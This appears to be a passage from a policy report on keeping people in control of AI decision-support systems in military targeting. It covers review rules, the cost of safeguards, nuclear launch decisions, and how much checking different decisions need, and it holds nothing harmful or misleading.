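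### The September hearing

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), explicitly mentioned decision support systems, unlike much of the debate on autonomous weapons. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre.

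None of them represented a command that uses Maven or a company that builds such tools, and the commission can't draft laws. Still, their warning is consistent with the arithmetic in Section 2 and with what happened at Minab, since approval guarantees only that a person could have stopped the strike.

### Britain and Australia

Summers explains that British targeting doctrine divides approval between a legal adviser, who considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser, who considers whether it should. A lawful strike on a commander in a crowded district may still turn the local population against the force or split a coalition. Summers argues that allies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and should agree now which judgments people will still make.

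Britain has a lawyer assess whether a strike is lawful and a policy adviser assess whether it is wise, which has an advantage over adding a second signature on the same question. But both advisers usually start from the same description of the target. If that description calls a school a naval building, the lawyer will find the strike lawful and the policy adviser may well approve it too.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published an article with draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because the army had not yet released formal doctrine. The article also compares the wording of several allies' policies. Differences in wording matter in coalitions because an Australian officer might have to approve a target under one standard of human judgment after an American system nominated it under another.

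### AI as a generator of options

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, propose that AI should generate options and people should make every decision. They cite automation bias and the moral deskilling described in Section 5. The Senate committee partly shares the concern about deskilling, and its draft would have the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' essential skills.

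Their account of automation bias includes a flight-simulator experiment from the late 1990s that measured errors of omission, which are rarely measured. People with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, compared with 97 percent for people without one. Those with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the other instruments were fully accurate.

The same experiment is a problem for the proposal, because an officer who receives three options from a machine may not look for a fourth, just as the participants didn't look at their instruments. Talbert's triage trap, from Section 2, would also work on an option generator.

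The proposal suits some tasks much better than others. A staff planning a river crossing has several reasonable choices, and officers can compare three proposed crossing points and add their own. But whether a building is a school has only one right answer, and if an outdated entry gets it wrong, three strike plans based on that entry would all destroy the school. For identification, it would be more useful to offer rival explanations of the evidence, such as "naval store" and "converted to civilian use", along with whatever observation would settle which is right.

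### Scope, data and human–machine interaction

CSET asks commanders to consider three things before they use a decision support system: whether its scope is well defined, whether the data support its conclusions, and what the people and the machine can do together as a single system. CSET doesn't restrict AI to one role.

In discussing scope, CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behavior. Software can calculate where a missile will land from its speed and direction. No comparable law determines what an enemy commander will do, and data on real wars are scarce. A screen may still show both kinds of prediction in the same way, as percentages.

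The criteria would have given a commander clear grounds to object to Maven in February 2026 on data, because many entries were years old, and on interaction, because some staff expected the software to detect outdated entries. There would have been little reason to object on scope, because ranking known sites is a well-defined task, so a commander who considered only what the software was built to do could have approved it.

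CSET also recommends that commanders set the time and place where a system may be used, that operators in lethal operations pass an examination, that units renew their certification regularly, and that a designated officer record incidents. These measures need not take much staff time. If 5,000 of Maven's users work on strikes and each takes a two-day course every year, the training would take 80,000 hours a year, or a little over 40 full-time jobs. The restriction on time and place would be harder to maintain. A commander who has certified a tool for one region will want to use it when war starts in another, where its tested error rate is least likely to hold.

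Recording incidents takes little effort and is probably undervalued. Mackiewicz (2026) goes further in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposing that independent boards investigate every failure that involves AI. When a review before a strike fails to protect people, such an investigation could still protect people at later targets. But the boards would need to know when AI was involved, and the armed force would have to let them see its logs.

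### Safeguards and their price

An independent second source, such as a recent photograph or a business listing, is the most promising safeguard for fixed targets. Comparing 1,000 buildings with public maps at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or seven analysts for one 12-hour shift. Filming each building with a drone for half an hour would take 500 flying hours, some of them within range of enemy air defences. A force would therefore have to reserve drone flights for buildings where the map check leaves doubt.

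The evidence for asking analysts to record their own judgment before they see the AI's is weaker, because many people in Section 3's experiments did this and still deferred to the AI. But a command could also use the records to learn how often analysts and software disagree and which of them is right, and then decide where to put its reviewers. This would add a moderate amount of work, about 33 hours for 1,000 targets at two minutes each. For objects that only the software noticed, the analyst could first see the image without the software's label.

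A minimum review time limits the number of targets a given staff can review. Under the assumptions in Section 2's table, ten reviewers who must spend ten minutes on each target can handle 480 in a shift and would catch 86 percent of the errors, up from 62 percent at 4.8 minutes. To keep reviewing 1,000 targets, the command would need 21 reviewers. The rule also doesn't control how reviewers spend the ten minutes, and a bored one may just wait for the time to pass. A better rule would require evidence: the software wouldn't release a planned target until a named person had attached a dated source for the building's present use. A careful reviewer with a good photograph could then finish in two minutes.

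### Nuclear decisions

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

The case for prohibiting AI is strongest for decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In simulated crises, language models changed their answers when the wording or even the language of the prompt changed, and no feasible test could show that a warning system is reliable enough. A country with missile submarines would also give up little under a ban, because it can retaliate after a first strike and so doesn't need to respond instantly. A country that fears losing its leaders and all its weapons at once has more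 reason to want an automatic response, though it would also run a greater risk of starting a war by mistake.

Even if AI is banned from making launch decisions, a president would still have only a few minutes to react to a warning, which software may have produced. For people to control the decision in practice, a government would also need to confirm warnings with a different kind of sensor and, during those minutes, keep language models from advising on whether to retaliate.

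### Sorting decisions by type

A force would waste effort if it applied all of these safeguards to every decision. How much checking a decision needs depends on whether anyone can undo it, how easily someone can tell that the AI is wrong, and how much time there is.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Can someone check the AI? | Time available | Reasonable role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to send a surveillance drone | Yes | Yes, from the footage | Minutes to hours | Decide, with spot checks |
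| Which intercepted messages to read first | Until someone acts on them | Only by sampling the rest | Hours | Rank |
| Whether to strike a building on a planned list | No | Yes, with a recent outside source | Days or more | Nominate, subject to a required check |
| Whether to attack a man whose phone records resemble a fighter's | No | Poorly | Usually hours or more | Collect evidence for and against |
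| Whether to shoot down a missile heading for a ship | No | Partly, from its speed and path | Seconds | Act within limits set beforehand |
| Whether to strike a launcher that is about to fire | No | Partly | Minutes | Recommend, with checks that depend on its tested precision |
| Whether to launch nuclear weapons | No | No | Minutes | None |

Suppose software decides where to send 50 surveillance drones a day, and 10 of them find nothing useful. The force has wasted 10 flights, and staff know it by the evening. If human planners would have wasted 15, the software should choose where the drones go. The main danger is that it never sends a drone to some valley because it has no sightings from there, so staff could send 5 of the 50 to places picked at random.

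Ranking messages is much harder to check, though it looks equally harmless. If a model sorts 10,000 intercepts and analysts read the top 200, they could also read 100 at random from the other 9,800. If those 100 contain nothing important, up to 3 percent of the unread messages, or nearly 300, could still matter by Section 8's rule of three. Such a sample can't show that a ranking is good, although it can expose a bad one. When the top-ranked messages contain nothing important, a commander therefore shouldn't treat that as evidence that nothing is happening.

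For a list of 1,000 buildings, the check against outside sources might leave 50 without any recent evidence of their use. The command can strike the other 950 and wait for photographs of the 50. Waiting removes 5 percent of the first day's targets, but delays strikes on most fixed buildings by only a few days. If an old list includes a school, the school will probably either be marked on a public map or be among the 50.

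The man with suspicious phone records is a harder case, because the data concern human behaviour and there may be no photograph to settle it. Suppose the software lists 100 men, of whom 90 are fighters. The command requires a second, independent sign, such as a sighting with a weapon, and finds it for 60 of the fighters and 1 of the civilians. The rule spares 9 civilians and lets 30 fighters go, so it is worth having if killing a civilian is more than 3.3 times as bad as letting a fighter go. The 90 percent threshold in Section 5 implied a ratio of 9, so a commander who accepts that threshold should accept this rule too. Counting the families in the men's houses would strengthen the case for the rule.

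A crew has no time to investigate a missile that will hit its ship in 20 seconds, so people have to decide earlier, by choosing the speeds, heights and directions of the targets the system may fire at. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting from senior review supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The Patriot shootdowns show the limits of this arrangement. When friendly aircraft are nearby, the system needs data from other sensors or a stricter setting, and the force must test both beforehand.

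### The costs of delay and distrust

Defenders of fast AI-assisted targeting can object that this approach counts the deaths caused by machines but not those caused by caution. A launcher that survives an extra ten minutes of checking may fire at a city. Soldiers who distrust a good system also make mistakes. The Australian trainees in Section 5 shot at people holding cameras while ignoring labels that could have helped them. Staffs without AI bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Strict rules restrain only the states that follow them, and an opponent who accepts more errors may strike first. If slower targeting prolongs a war, many more people could die than any review would save.

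Part of this objection can be put into numbers, using the launcher that is about to fire. Suppose that an attack on a wrongly identified vehicle kills 4 people and that a missile from a real launcher kills 2. A ten-minute check catches 80 percent of the wrong identifications, but 20 percent of the real launchers fire in the meantime. Checking then saves lives overall only if:

p × 0.8 × 4 > (1 − p) × 0.2 × 2

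The share of the software's identifications that are wrong is p, and the condition holds when p is above about 11 percent. If 5 of every 100 identifications are wrong, striking at once leads to 20 deaths and checking first leads to 42. If 30 are wrong, the deaths are 120 and 52 respectively.

The objection is therefore right about some systems and wrong about others. A commander can't tell which without a measured error rate for the conditions at hand, so the objection is an argument for testing. Many people, and the law, also treat killing civilians through carelessness as worse than failing to prevent an enemy from killing, and adding up deaths leaves out this important difference. Giving more weight to deaths caused by carelessness would lower the 11 percent, but not to zero.

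The point about opponents is strongest in air defence and against mobile launchers, where the enemy sets the pace. French and Lindsay note that the popular idea that the faster decision-maker wins came from settings such as air combat, and that critics doubt it applies to fighting in cities, where a quick bad decision may be worse than a late one. The point is weak for buildings that have been on a target list for years. The United States chose the date of its attack, 28 February 2026, and nothing Iran did that day obliged anyone to strike the Minab site that morning without updating its entry on the list.

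Restraint does not always help the opponent. Summers argues that good oversight is a strategic advantage, because a force that kills civilians by mistake loses allies and local informants. That is plausible but hard to measure, and it would not help a crew under missile attack. A force that expects to fight a fast opponent can do much of its checking in peacetime, when analysts have months to examine fixed sites, and keep its reviewers for targets that appear only after fighting starts.
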